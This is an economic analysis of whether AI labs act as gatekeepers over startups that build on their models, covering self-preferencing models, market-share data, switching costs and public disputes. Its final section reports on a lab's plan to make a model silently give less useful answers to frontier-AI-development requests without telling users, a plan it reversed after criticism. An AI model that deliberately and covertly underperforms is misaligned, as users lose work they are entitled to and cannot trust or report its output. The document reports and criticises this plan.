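*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) works out when a lab would gain by giving its own application better service than it gives its customers. In the paper's economic model, one lab sells API access to its AI model and also runs an application. Identical startups build competing applications on the same AI model. Consumers choose among the applications by quality and price, but their tastes differ, so an application that gets slightly worse loses only some of its users.

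An application's quality depends partly on the lab's service (its speed, reliability, limits and features) and partly on the startup's own work:

Quality = α × service + (1 − α) × own work

The number α lies between zero and one, and would be high for a coding tool that mostly passes requests to the model. It would be lower for a product like Halden if its own checks and archive matter a lot. Better service costs the lab more to provide. The lab first sets its API price and everyone's level of service, then the startups decide whether to take part, and finally they invest, set their prices and compete for consumers.

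Besanson finds that the lab gives its own application better service when

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is what the lab gains by drawing users to its own application, where *m* is the lab's profit per user of that application, *S* is the application's market share, and *s* is each startup's share. The right side is the API income the lab loses when startups close, move to another supplier or send some of their requests elsewhere. Here *p* is the API price, *ρ* is the chance that a startup takes part, *η* measures how strongly startups respond to worse service, and *q* is the service they get.

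Discrimination therefore grows when applications depend heavily on the lab's service and when the lab's own application is very profitable. It shrinks when startups leave readily and when the API price is high, because the lab then loses more revenue with each startup that leaves. Worse service also harms consumers because a startup that is losing users earns less from each improvement, so it puts less work into its product. The effect of having more startups is unclear because it depends on how market shares change.

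Besanson extends the model to a lab that changes its behaviour over time. At first the lab treats startups well so that they build on its model. Once switching has become expensive, it lets the service get worse until the startups are almost ready to leave. For example, if Halden could keep $35,000 a month with another lab, but switching cost $7,000 a month, its current lab could reduce what Halden keeps to about $28,000 a month before Halden left. Startups that foresee this may never enter the market.

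Another extension covers assistants that choose a service on the user's behalf, like the agent that picks a lease checker for a shopkeeper. The lab favours its own service more when that service is very profitable, when users pay little attention, and when outsiders can't easily see how the assistant chose. A lab can also reserve its strongest model for selected partners, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models. Besanson argues that a lab can profit from the gap between that model and the publicly available ones for as long as it withholds the model. This is true if there is only one supplier, but in practice the advantage would last only until another lab sold an equally good model.

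Besanson also applies the model to particular companies, using baseline values meant to keep the service gap between zero and 0.3. The reported gap is 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business, since roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and the API. Besanson calls these figures a comparison of risks, not estimates, because many of the inputs are judgements. They deserve little weight even as a comparison, because the published inputs don't seem to produce them. With Google's values and Besanson's standard assumptions, the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.05, whatever Google's market share. The reasoning about what the lab gains and loses doesn't depend on these numbers.

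A more basic limit is that the economic model has only one supplier, while Besanson counts three major ones in the real market. Besanson defends the simplification by arguing that a product built around one AI model's features can depend on that model's supplier even when others exist. But software that sends each request to whichever lab is best or cheapest weakens a supplier's incentive to discriminate.

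### When degrading a customer's access pays

A simpler example shows the main trade-off. Suppose a lab earns $20 a month on each user of a startup's product and $60 a month on each user of its own competing product. The startup has 10,000 users, and the lab slows its service enough to drive away 1,000 of them.

If a lab degrades a startup's access and 1,000 users leave the startup, the lab loses $20 a month for each of them, or $20,000. It gains $60 a month for each one who switches to its own product. If 400 switch, the lab gains $24,000 and ends up $4,000 ahead. If only 300 switch, it gains $18,000 and is $2,000 worse off. Degrading the startup's access is therefore profitable if more than one third of the users who leave switch to the lab's product, because $20 is one third of $60.

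The threshold depends on how much the lab earns from each of the startup's users and from each user of its own product. If the lab earned $50 on each of the startup's users, more than five-sixths of those who left would have to switch to the lab's product. A startup that pays the lab more is therefore safer, though the payments themselves might put it out of business.

The lab also keeps earning $20 from any user who moves to another startup that buys from it. If 300 of the 1,000 users did this, the lab would need only 234 of the remaining 700 to switch to its own product. A lab that supplies most of the startups in a market therefore risks less by mistreating one of them.

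A shortage of chips might lead the lab to slow the startup's service even if it didn't want to drive the startup out. If the lab can serve only a limited number of people, and each needs the same amount of computing, every user it serves through the startup takes the place of one who could bring in $60. The startup would suffer just as much from the slowdown, whatever the lab's motive.

### How a rival supplier changes the result

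If a second lab sells a similar product, some of the departing users will switch to it. Suppose the 1,000 split evenly among the two labs' products and two startups that use other models. The first lab gets 250, who bring in $15,000 a month, but it still loses $5,000 overall.

The startup can also move to the second lab and take its users with it. The first lab would then lose $200,000 a month, while the plan could gain it at most $4,000. Even a 2% chance of that loss would make the plan unprofitable. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want the law to forbid unjust discrimination by labs, but a credible threat to leave would deter much of it without a law.

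That threat depends on the second lab's willingness to supply the startup, and it may not be willing if it has a competing product too. Suppose the first lab refuses service altogether. The second lab could earn $200,000 a month by supplying the startup. If it also refused, the startup would close, and its 10,000 users might divide evenly between the two labs' products. Each lab would gain 5,000 users worth $300,000 a month. Both labs would therefore do better by refusing, even without any agreement between them.

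With three equal labs, each would get a third of the startup's users if it closed, and would gain as much by refusing to supply it as by supplying it. With four, each would gain only $150,000 from the closure, so at least one would rather supply the startup. On these numbers, adding a second supplier does little to protect a startup that every lab wants to shut down, but adding a fourth is enough to protect it.

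The example is harsh because it assumes every user would move to a lab's product. The startup could also offer the second lab more than $20 per user. An open-weight model would help the startup most, because a cloud company with no competing application could run the model and would gain nothing if the startup closed. For a company in Halden's position, one such supplier with a good enough model may be worth more than several labs that also sell lease readers.

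### Questions that need data

Economic theory identifies which quantities matter, but data on most of them are missing. Average prices are the best documented. An OECD index in *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* (2026) shows that the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. This decline could reflect falling costs, strong competition between labs, or a price war in which labs sell at a loss and only a few will survive.

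The result of the worked example depends on the share of departing users who would go to the lab, and nobody outside the companies seems to know that share. A short outage of one lab's API might help researchers estimate it, if they could see where the users of each affected product went that day. They would have to account for users who waited for the service to return. After Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store, experts for Apple and Epic had detailed records but still disagreed widely about how much spending moved elsewhere.

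Besanson proposes to measure how readily startups leave by counting active developers before and after a lab changes its terms. To measure the service gap, testers would repeatedly send identical requests through the lab's own application and its API at the same time of day for months. Besanson knew of no such systematic public measurements in April 2026. The comparison is difficult because the lab's application often includes hidden instructions, stored answers and search tools that the API lacks. Some of these are ordinary product features, and others could be a way of favouring the lab's own product.

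Data on whether AI-assisted research is widening the leaders' advantage would have to come from inside the labs, where *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends surveys and field experiments. A lab could, for instance, give some research teams its newest internal model and others the previous one, then compare their progress. The labs would have to agree to such studies, and a lab that found its lead was growing quickly might not want to tell its competitors or regulators.

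## What market data show about dominance and choice

Investors, payment companies and journalists have estimated some of the quantities in these theories, such as what businesses spend on AI, how many labs they buy from, and how long they take to change models. But a lab's market share depends on what counts as the market. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for business AI in 2025, which range from $37 billion for US companies' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A lab with $10 billion in sales would have 27% of the first market and less than 1% of the second.

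Competition authorities often define a market by asking what customers would do if prices rose slightly. Suppose all the labs raised their API prices by 10%. If enough companies like Halden switched to open-weight models to make the increase unprofitable, closed and open-weight models would belong to one market. If most customers stayed and paid, the closed models would be a market of their own. The published figures use simpler categories, and the leading companies differ from one category to the next.

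### Who leads in which market

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a widely quoted source on business spending, estimates how much companies pay for models through APIs. Menlo surveyed about 400 US decision-makers, who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which ranks first in its estimates.

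Ramp, which handles companies' card and bill payments, counts how many of its US customers pay each lab. Its economist Ara Kharazian (2026) reports the October results in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Many large companies pay through other providers, so Ramp's figures are a poor guide to large companies. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, that asked companies which platform they mainly build AI agents on. The respondents volunteered, and many came from mid-sized companies outside technology.

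Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile written for investors, gives the number of people who use each chatbot. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* covers startups' sales.

| Measure | Leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs, September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Business spending on coding tools, September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, together about 70% | Menlo Ventures |
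| US businesses that pay each lab, October 2026 | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | Kharazian |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | Marshall |
| Chatbot users, August 2026 | ChatGPT over 1 billion a week, Gemini over 1 billion a month | Sacra |
| Revenue of AI startups, by May 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, together 89% | The Information |
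| Total revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic $17 billion, OpenAI $10 billion | Pejic |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in business spending, but ChatGPT and Gemini lead among consumers. Weinberg warned about that pair in *Is consumer AI heading for a duopoly?* after finding that people were downloading Gemini about as often as ChatGPT. He speaks for DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. Claude matters much less in the consumer market. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer called it "just not competitive" as a consumer platform.

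The Information's 89% figure covers only startups, which excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, so hardly any other pair could have come out on top. The figure is good evidence that the two labs earn far more than other young AI companies, but Halden can't use it to judge whether Google would be a good alternative.

Surveys of the same market can also differ on which company leads. Menlo put OpenAI's share of API spending at 27% in 2025, behind Anthropic's 40%. But a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* put OpenAI's share of companies' spending on models at about 56%. Menlo invests in Anthropic and a16z invests in OpenAI, so each found its own company in the lead. The difference could come from who was surveyed rather than from bias. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, a16z polled 100 executives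 at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and such companies may have signed with OpenAI early and stayed.

Market data support counting three leading AI labs as readily as two. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 69% of what businesses spend on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third for ability, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

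The labs' strength in applications is mostly in coding. Annual spending on their coding tools grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on competing tools grew to $10 billion. Established software companies receive 68% of AI spending in human resources and 91% in IT departments. Those two markets are small, at $0.9 billion and $1.6 billion, so the labs may not have reached them yet.

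Revenue figures can also be misleading. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its latest rate, so it is higher than actual sales for a fast-growing company. Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives only $68 billion, and the same calculation for OpenAI gives $40 billion.

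### A number for concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000. A market with two equal companies scores 5,000, and one with ten equal companies scores 1,000. Squaring makes a few large shares count for much more than many small ones.

Menlo's shares of API spending for 2026 give

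55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% of spending could add at most 25. The 2025 shares of 40%, 27% and 21% add 2,770 to the index, and the remaining 12% could add at most 144. The index therefore rose by more than 1,100 points in a year. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. On Menlo's figures, that number fell from about three and a half to about two and a half. Google's 89% share of US searches would contribute 7,921 points by itself. Business API spending is therefore highly concentrated, but much less so than search.

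The result depends heavily on the choice of market. VentureBeat's figures for agent platforms give about 1,800 points for the three named companies, and at most about 2,100 in total if no other platform was more popular than Anthropic's. That is around half of the score from Menlo's figures, though VentureBeat measured share by number of companies and Menlo by dollars spent. Menlo's method also probably understates Google's share because, as Pejic points out, Google sells much of its business AI inside its office software and cloud service, where it doesn't appear as API spending.

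The index also leaves out how easily customers can leave and new suppliers can enter. Two companies that each hold half the market might compete hard for every customer, or might both know that their customers won't switch. The index treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated, although Google owns about a seventh of Anthropic.

### How many labs customers use

A gatekeeper's first source of power is that other companies can hardly do without it. Multi-homing by customers is evidence against this.

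Kharazian's figures imply that buying AI from more than one lab is very common. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, which adds up to 85.4%. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both labs. That is at least half of the businesses that paid for AI. Among the very large companies in the a16z survey, 78% used OpenAI's models in live products and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both.

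But a company that pays two labs can still depend on each. It might buy ChatGPT for its office staff and Claude Code for its programmers, and neither group could easily use the other's tool. Halden's ability to switch depends on whether one product can run on either lab's model. Sacra reports that companies often move work between OpenAI and Anthropic when a new release changes which model is best. It also cites a November Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Spellbook's business is much like Halden's, so its move is useful evidence that such a company can leave a lab.

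No single lab therefore meets the first condition as a supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI together come closer, since they received 86% of API spending in September, up from 67% a year earlier. A company could still avoid both by buying from Google, SpaceXAI or a cloud company that runs open-weight models, though few seem to want to, at least for work they spend a lot on.

There is less evidence on whether businesses need a lab to reach customers. Over a billion people use ChatGPT each week, but most of them don't yet use it to buy things. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote in June that shopping through AI agents "doesn't really exist". If he is right, ChatGPT has as large an audience as a gatekeeper, but it doesn't yet have the control over sales that Apple has on the iPhone.

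A supplier also has less power over a customer whose business it needs. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so each of them can probably bargain. Halden spends $180,000 a year, which would put it among the roughly 11,900 customers that spent more than $100,000 with Anthropic in the past year. But it can't bargain, because its spending is about $5 of every $1 million that Anthropic took in.

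### What it costs to switch

The second condition for a gatekeeper is that leaving is difficult. In October, VentureBeat asked people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees whether they had replaced the model in a live product during the past year. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% had. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

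Among the companies that replaced a model, 45% either had to rework their product because its performance fell or went back to the old model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers fit their software to one model and a new one may behave differently. Fine-tuning makes switching harder. Ren Zhang of PayPal said her company now fine-tunes less because it has to repeat the work for each new model.

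Suppose Halden pays an engineer $12,000 a month and switching labs takes six weeks of the engineer's time, or $18,000. If its lab doubled the price, Halden would pay another $15,000 a month, and switching would pay for itself in about five weeks. If the lab raised the price by 10%, Halden would pay only $1,500 more a month, and switching would take a year to pay for itself. By then several new models would have come out. Switching costs of this size would let a lab impose small price increases without losing customers like Halden, but not large ones.

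The survey doesn't separately measure the work of leaving a lab, because it covered any replacement of a model, including an upgrade to the same lab's next version. If an upgrade also takes weeks, Halden has to do much of that work even if it stays, and moving to another lab may add little. The survey also missed very small companies like Halden and companies that wanted to switch but found it too expensive.

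Router software, which sends each request to a chosen model, makes some switching easier. Marshall found companies using routers to move simple work to cheaper models. But Varun Talwar, whose company Tetrate sells a router, admitted that it can't yet fully match models to tasks. His customers try it with one team first and expand its use only if the answers remain as good and costs fall.

Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago. Sacra reports that Anthropic's was about 900%, so customers who had together paid $100 were now paying about $900. Very few companies have a rate close to this. The figure shows that the group is buying much more, but not that its members are unable to leave, because higher spending by those who stay can hide the loss of those who go.

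### Prices and profit margins

A company with market power can keep its prices high, but AI prices have been falling. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.) In November it released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. If Halden used Fable 5.2 for everything, its monthly bill would drop from $15,000 to $12,000.

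Kharazian reports that the average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell by 21% in one month. Some of that fall may come from customers choosing cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no lab changes a price. Anthropic's own accounts avoid this problem. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found in the company's share prospectus that discounts and lower prices on new models had cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Anthropic probably wouldn't have given up that money if its customers had no alternative.

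Closed models still cost much more than open ones. Yue (2026), in *Global enterprise AI spending reaches $176.8 billion*, a Chinese report on Menlo's study, gives average prices of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. Open models' share of the tokens that US companies used rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% because their prices had dropped by about two-thirds.

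Customers who pay five times as much for a closed model as for an open one must think it is better or find it hard to switch. Either would give the labs some power over price. The price difference overstates that power, though, because the best closed models probably cost more to run.

The labs' profit margins are far below the App Store's, which is estimated at over 75%. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. Excluding employees' share awards and a $2 billion charge for matching their charitable donations, its profit margin was 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter.

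Gross margin is a better guide to pricing power than operating profit, because it leaves out the cost of developing the next model. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. The estimate was based on data on computing use and was made before Anthropic published its accounts.

Low profits don't necessarily mean strong competition. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on computing it rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts. Suppliers of chips and data centres may therefore be collecting profits that a lab would otherwise keep. Anthropic expects to replace this computing with cheaper capacity. If its costs then fall while its API prices stay the same, that will be better evidence of market power than anything in its accounts so far.

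### The case that models are becoming interchangeable

The best argument against the comparison with Apple and Google is that AI models are becoming commodities. In July, Evans observed that the top few labs overtake one another every month or two and that none has a lasting lead or an obvious way to get one. He saw no clear barrier to entry "beyond cash".

Evans's evidence was the recovery of SpaceXAI and Meta. SpaceXAI had released a version of Grok that was among the best models for its price, and Meta's new Muse Spark wasn't far behind. Neither company had overtaken the leaders, but both were competitive on value, which Evans thought customers had begun to care about much more.

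The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, and Kharazian expects a three-way race that will push prices down further. Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon worked about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

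Open-weight models also limit what the labs can charge. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December he put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average delay of four months since January 2026. Halden might do perfectly well with a model that is three months behind, because a small shopkeeper's lease is no harder to read than it was in September.

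It wouldn't need to own the machines or send its customers' leases to China. Sacra notes that American companies such as Fireworks run the earlier Kimi K3, which came out in July, on computers in the US and don't keep the data. The coding-tool company Cursor, which once spent nearly all its revenue on the labs' APIs, built its Composer 2.5 model from one of Moonshot's.

Benchmarks may overstate how well the open models perform, however. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The gap also changes with each release. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, acknowledges in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that it "resets every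 release cycle".

The supply of open models is also concentrated. Yue reports that Moonshot's Kimi models receive 61% of US companies' spending on open models, and that Chinese models together receive 89%. Moonshot can't withdraw a model that others have downloaded, but it could stop publishing new ones. Evans relayed a Reuters report that the Chinese government was considering export controls on open models, and Mozilla says that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. Either government could therefore weaken Halden's main alternative to the labs.

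### Why the leaders kept growing

The labs have faced a similar threat before. DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model in January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value in one day (Nicolas, 2026, *The moat is moot*). Investors feared that nobody would keep paying for expensive models or for the chips to train them.

Companies' spending on models rose from $3.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025, according to Menlo Ventures figures in heise online's *Changing of the guard*. Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put DeepSeek's share of business use at that point at 1%. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later.

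Nicolas, a blogger, explains this by distinguishing models from the labs that make them. The price of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, so a model soon becomes a commodity, but a lab that keeps releasing better models always has something new to sell. Customer spending seems to fit this explanation. The labs' most capable models received 69.5% of the spending Kharazian tracked in October, up slightly from September, even though much cheaper models were available.

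Revenue growth is good evidence against the prediction that open models would ruin the labs. It is weaker evidence against the claim that labs lack market power, because a company in a fast-growing market can sell far more every year without being able to raise its prices. Anthropic, for example, cut its prices while its revenue grew.

The newest figures are also less favourable to the labs than those of 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. In October, Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens than in September, and 2.1% more on OpenAI's. One slow month among Ramp's customers is weak evidence of a wider slowdown. But Kimi K3 and its successor are serious competitors, unlike DeepSeek's model, which had 1% of business use.

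### How long a lead lasts

The fifth condition for a gatekeeper is a lasting position, and no lab has held one among business customers. OpenAI's share of the market fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by the middle of 2025, when Anthropic led with 32%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). Google's share of API spending then fell from 21% to 9% in one year. Apple's standard commission, by comparison, lasted for more than a decade.

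The lead also changes over shorter periods, though some of these changes are only noise. Microsoft, Anthropic, Microsoft again and then OpenAI came first in VentureBeat's surveys between spring and August 2026, but Marshall warns that the mix of respondents changed each time. In September, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's at OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. That month, businesses on Ramp also began to spend more on OpenAI's Astra than on Anthropic's Fable.

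These changes protect Halden from depending permanently on one lab. They don't show that power is spreading out, because the customers Google lost went mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two labs can keep overtaking each other while their combined share grows.

A third company could still break in, and by Evans's account it would mainly need money. But it would need a lot of it. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and Sacra adds that $70 billion of this is due within a year. Few companies could match that spending, though Google, Meta and SpaceX have come closest this year. Their competition should lower Halden's bill, but it would leave the supply of the best models with a handful of very large companies, including Google, which is already a gatekeeper in phones and search.

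## How the labs have treated companies that build on their models

The evidence on how labs treat customers that start to compete with them, or that a rival wants to buy, comes from a handful of public disputes. Market shares and prices show only how labs treat their customers on average. The disputes are a skewed sample, because journalists report when a lab cuts a company off but not when an API works normally. Anthropic has thousands of large customers, so even a hundred serious disputes would involve only a small share of them.

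The sample may also leave out real harm. A startup that still needs its supplier has a good reason to keep quiet, and one that is getting slightly worse service may not realise it has grounds to complain. Anthropic features in most of the known disputes, perhaps only because companies spend more on its API than on OpenAI's.

### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several labs' models. In early June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it had been selling the company for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of "less than five days of notice", according to TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*.

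Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reported to be buying Windsurf. He told a conference that it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to a direct rival, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He added that Anthropic was short of computing power and was waiting for new capacity from Amazon.

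Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would harm many other companies. According to its own account, Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), it bought some capacity from other companies that run Claude, but not enough, so it removed direct access to the older Claude models for free and trial users. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to draw users there. Anyone with an Anthropic account could still enter a personal key and pay Anthropic directly.

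On 16 July Windsurf restored direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, for all its paying users. By then OpenAI's purchase had fallen through and Cognition, another coding company, had bought Windsurf. The timing fits Kaplan's first reason better than his second, though Amazon's new capacity could also have arrived during those six weeks. Competition with Claude Code doesn't seem to explain the cutoff by itself, because Anthropic kept selling to Cursor, a larger competitor, for at least another year.

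Windsurf's case matters to startups that hope a lab will buy them. If OpenAI made an offer for Halden, Halden might lose access to Claude before signing anything, since a press report was enough in Windsurf's case. A buyer would pay less for a company about to lose one of its suppliers.

### Claude Design and Claude Code

According to The Information, as reported by The Decoder, Anthropic asked the design software companies Figma and Canva to take part as partners weeks before it launched its own design tool, Claude Design. Just before the release, Anthropic added so many features that Claude Design competed directly with their products. The Decoder gives no explanation from Anthropic.

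Figma pulled out of the partnership, and Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, left Figma's board. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said at an investors' event that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". A partner normally shares plans that it would hide from a competitor, and Krieger's board seat made the conflict of interest worse, though Anthropic might answer that products often grow in the last weeks before a launch. Field's complaint was about honesty, and nothing in the account suggests that Anthropic cut off either company's access to its models.

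Cursor struggled to compete with Claude Code mainly because of price. Anthropic sold Cursor its models through the API and launched Claude Code, a competing coding tool, in 2025. Cursor had to pay for every token, while Claude Code subscribers paid a flat fee. If an estimate cited by Ben Thompson is right, a subscription can buy usage that would cost 40 times the subscription price at API rates. No startup paying those rates could match that offer for long.

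The comparison exaggerates Cursor's disadvantage, because few subscribers use their full allowance and large API customers often get discounts. Still, a lab can undercut a dependent company without raising the API price or slowing the service, by selling its own product for less than the company pays for the model. Cursor eventually reduced its dependence by building its own model.

### OpenClaw and flat-rate subscriptions

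OpenClaw is free software that runs AI agents around the clock. Many of its users ran it on an ordinary Claude subscription. According to VentureBeat, a $20 plan could run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API.

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped covering the use of Claude with OpenClaw under its subscription plans. People could still use the two together, but they had to pay for the API or for "extra usage" on top of their plan (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). Axios saw the change as part of the labs' effort to control costs, capacity and how people use their models. The Next Web (2026) reported that costs could rise by up to 50 times, so someone who had been paying $20 a month could face a bill of $1,000. OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, though he had joined OpenAI two months earlier, which gave him a reason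 to dislike Anthropic's policy.

In May, Anthropic announced that subscriptions would work with outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit worth between $20 and $200. Some customers accused the company of "gaslighting" and said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it. Anthropic paused the new system on 15 June, the day it was due to start. According to a notice in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use of outside apps would still count against the normal subscription limits.

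Zed, an independent code editor, told its users that Anthropic's abandoned plan would have charged programmers against the separate credit for running Claude Code inside Zed, but not for running it directly. The model and the program were the same in both cases, so this looks like self-preferencing. However, the plan would also have moved one of Anthropic's own features, a command that runs Claude without a person at the keyboard, to the separate credit. That suggests Anthropic was at least partly trying to separate people from automated programs, which use far more computing.

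### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would send requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user each time.

A fourth restriction appeared only in the system card, the 319-page document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. It covered requests that seemed aimed at building a frontier model, such as help designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, in which the company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

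Three requests in ten thousand is very few, and Halden would probably never have sent one of them. But if the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have applied to at least 30% of their requests. They are probably much heavier users than average, which would make the true proportion lower. Even so, the overall figure is a poor guide to how the limits would affect a company that trains models.

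Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for restricting this work. The company didn't want to speed up other developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, and its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's separate reason for hiding the limits. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weak points, and that a hidden one could also be narrower, with very few false alarms.

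AI researchers protested the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected many of their objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that labs exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude becoming "a bit dumb" when someone asked for help with AI for Alzheimer's disease.

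Some critics objected to the secrecy more than to the restriction. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic had the right to filter requests about cybersecurity and biology openly, even though the filters could be frustrating. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected more fundamentally that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else. He proposed that the leading lab should stop using its best model for that work and let others use it (Fortune, 2026).

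*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains how hidden limits can do harm beyond the requests they affect. The line between building frontier models and other AI research is blurry. Hardly any of the safety researchers its author spoke to could tell which side their work fell on, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Users had also helped Anthropic correct earlier safeguards by reporting false alarms, but they could not report ones they never saw. Anthropic could also have expanded the limits later without anyone outside the company noticing.

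Anthropic reversed its decision on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff." By 11 June it had revised the system card. The Claude apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, and developers can arrange for another model to answer instead. Anthropic warned that visible limits would catch more harmless requests.

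The restriction itself stayed in place after a government order that took Fable 5 offline for a time. In September, Anthropic was charging customers for requests it refused on these grounds, even if the model had produced no output. The company said the charge would deter large-scale probing of its safeguards, and that it measured few false alarms in this category. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

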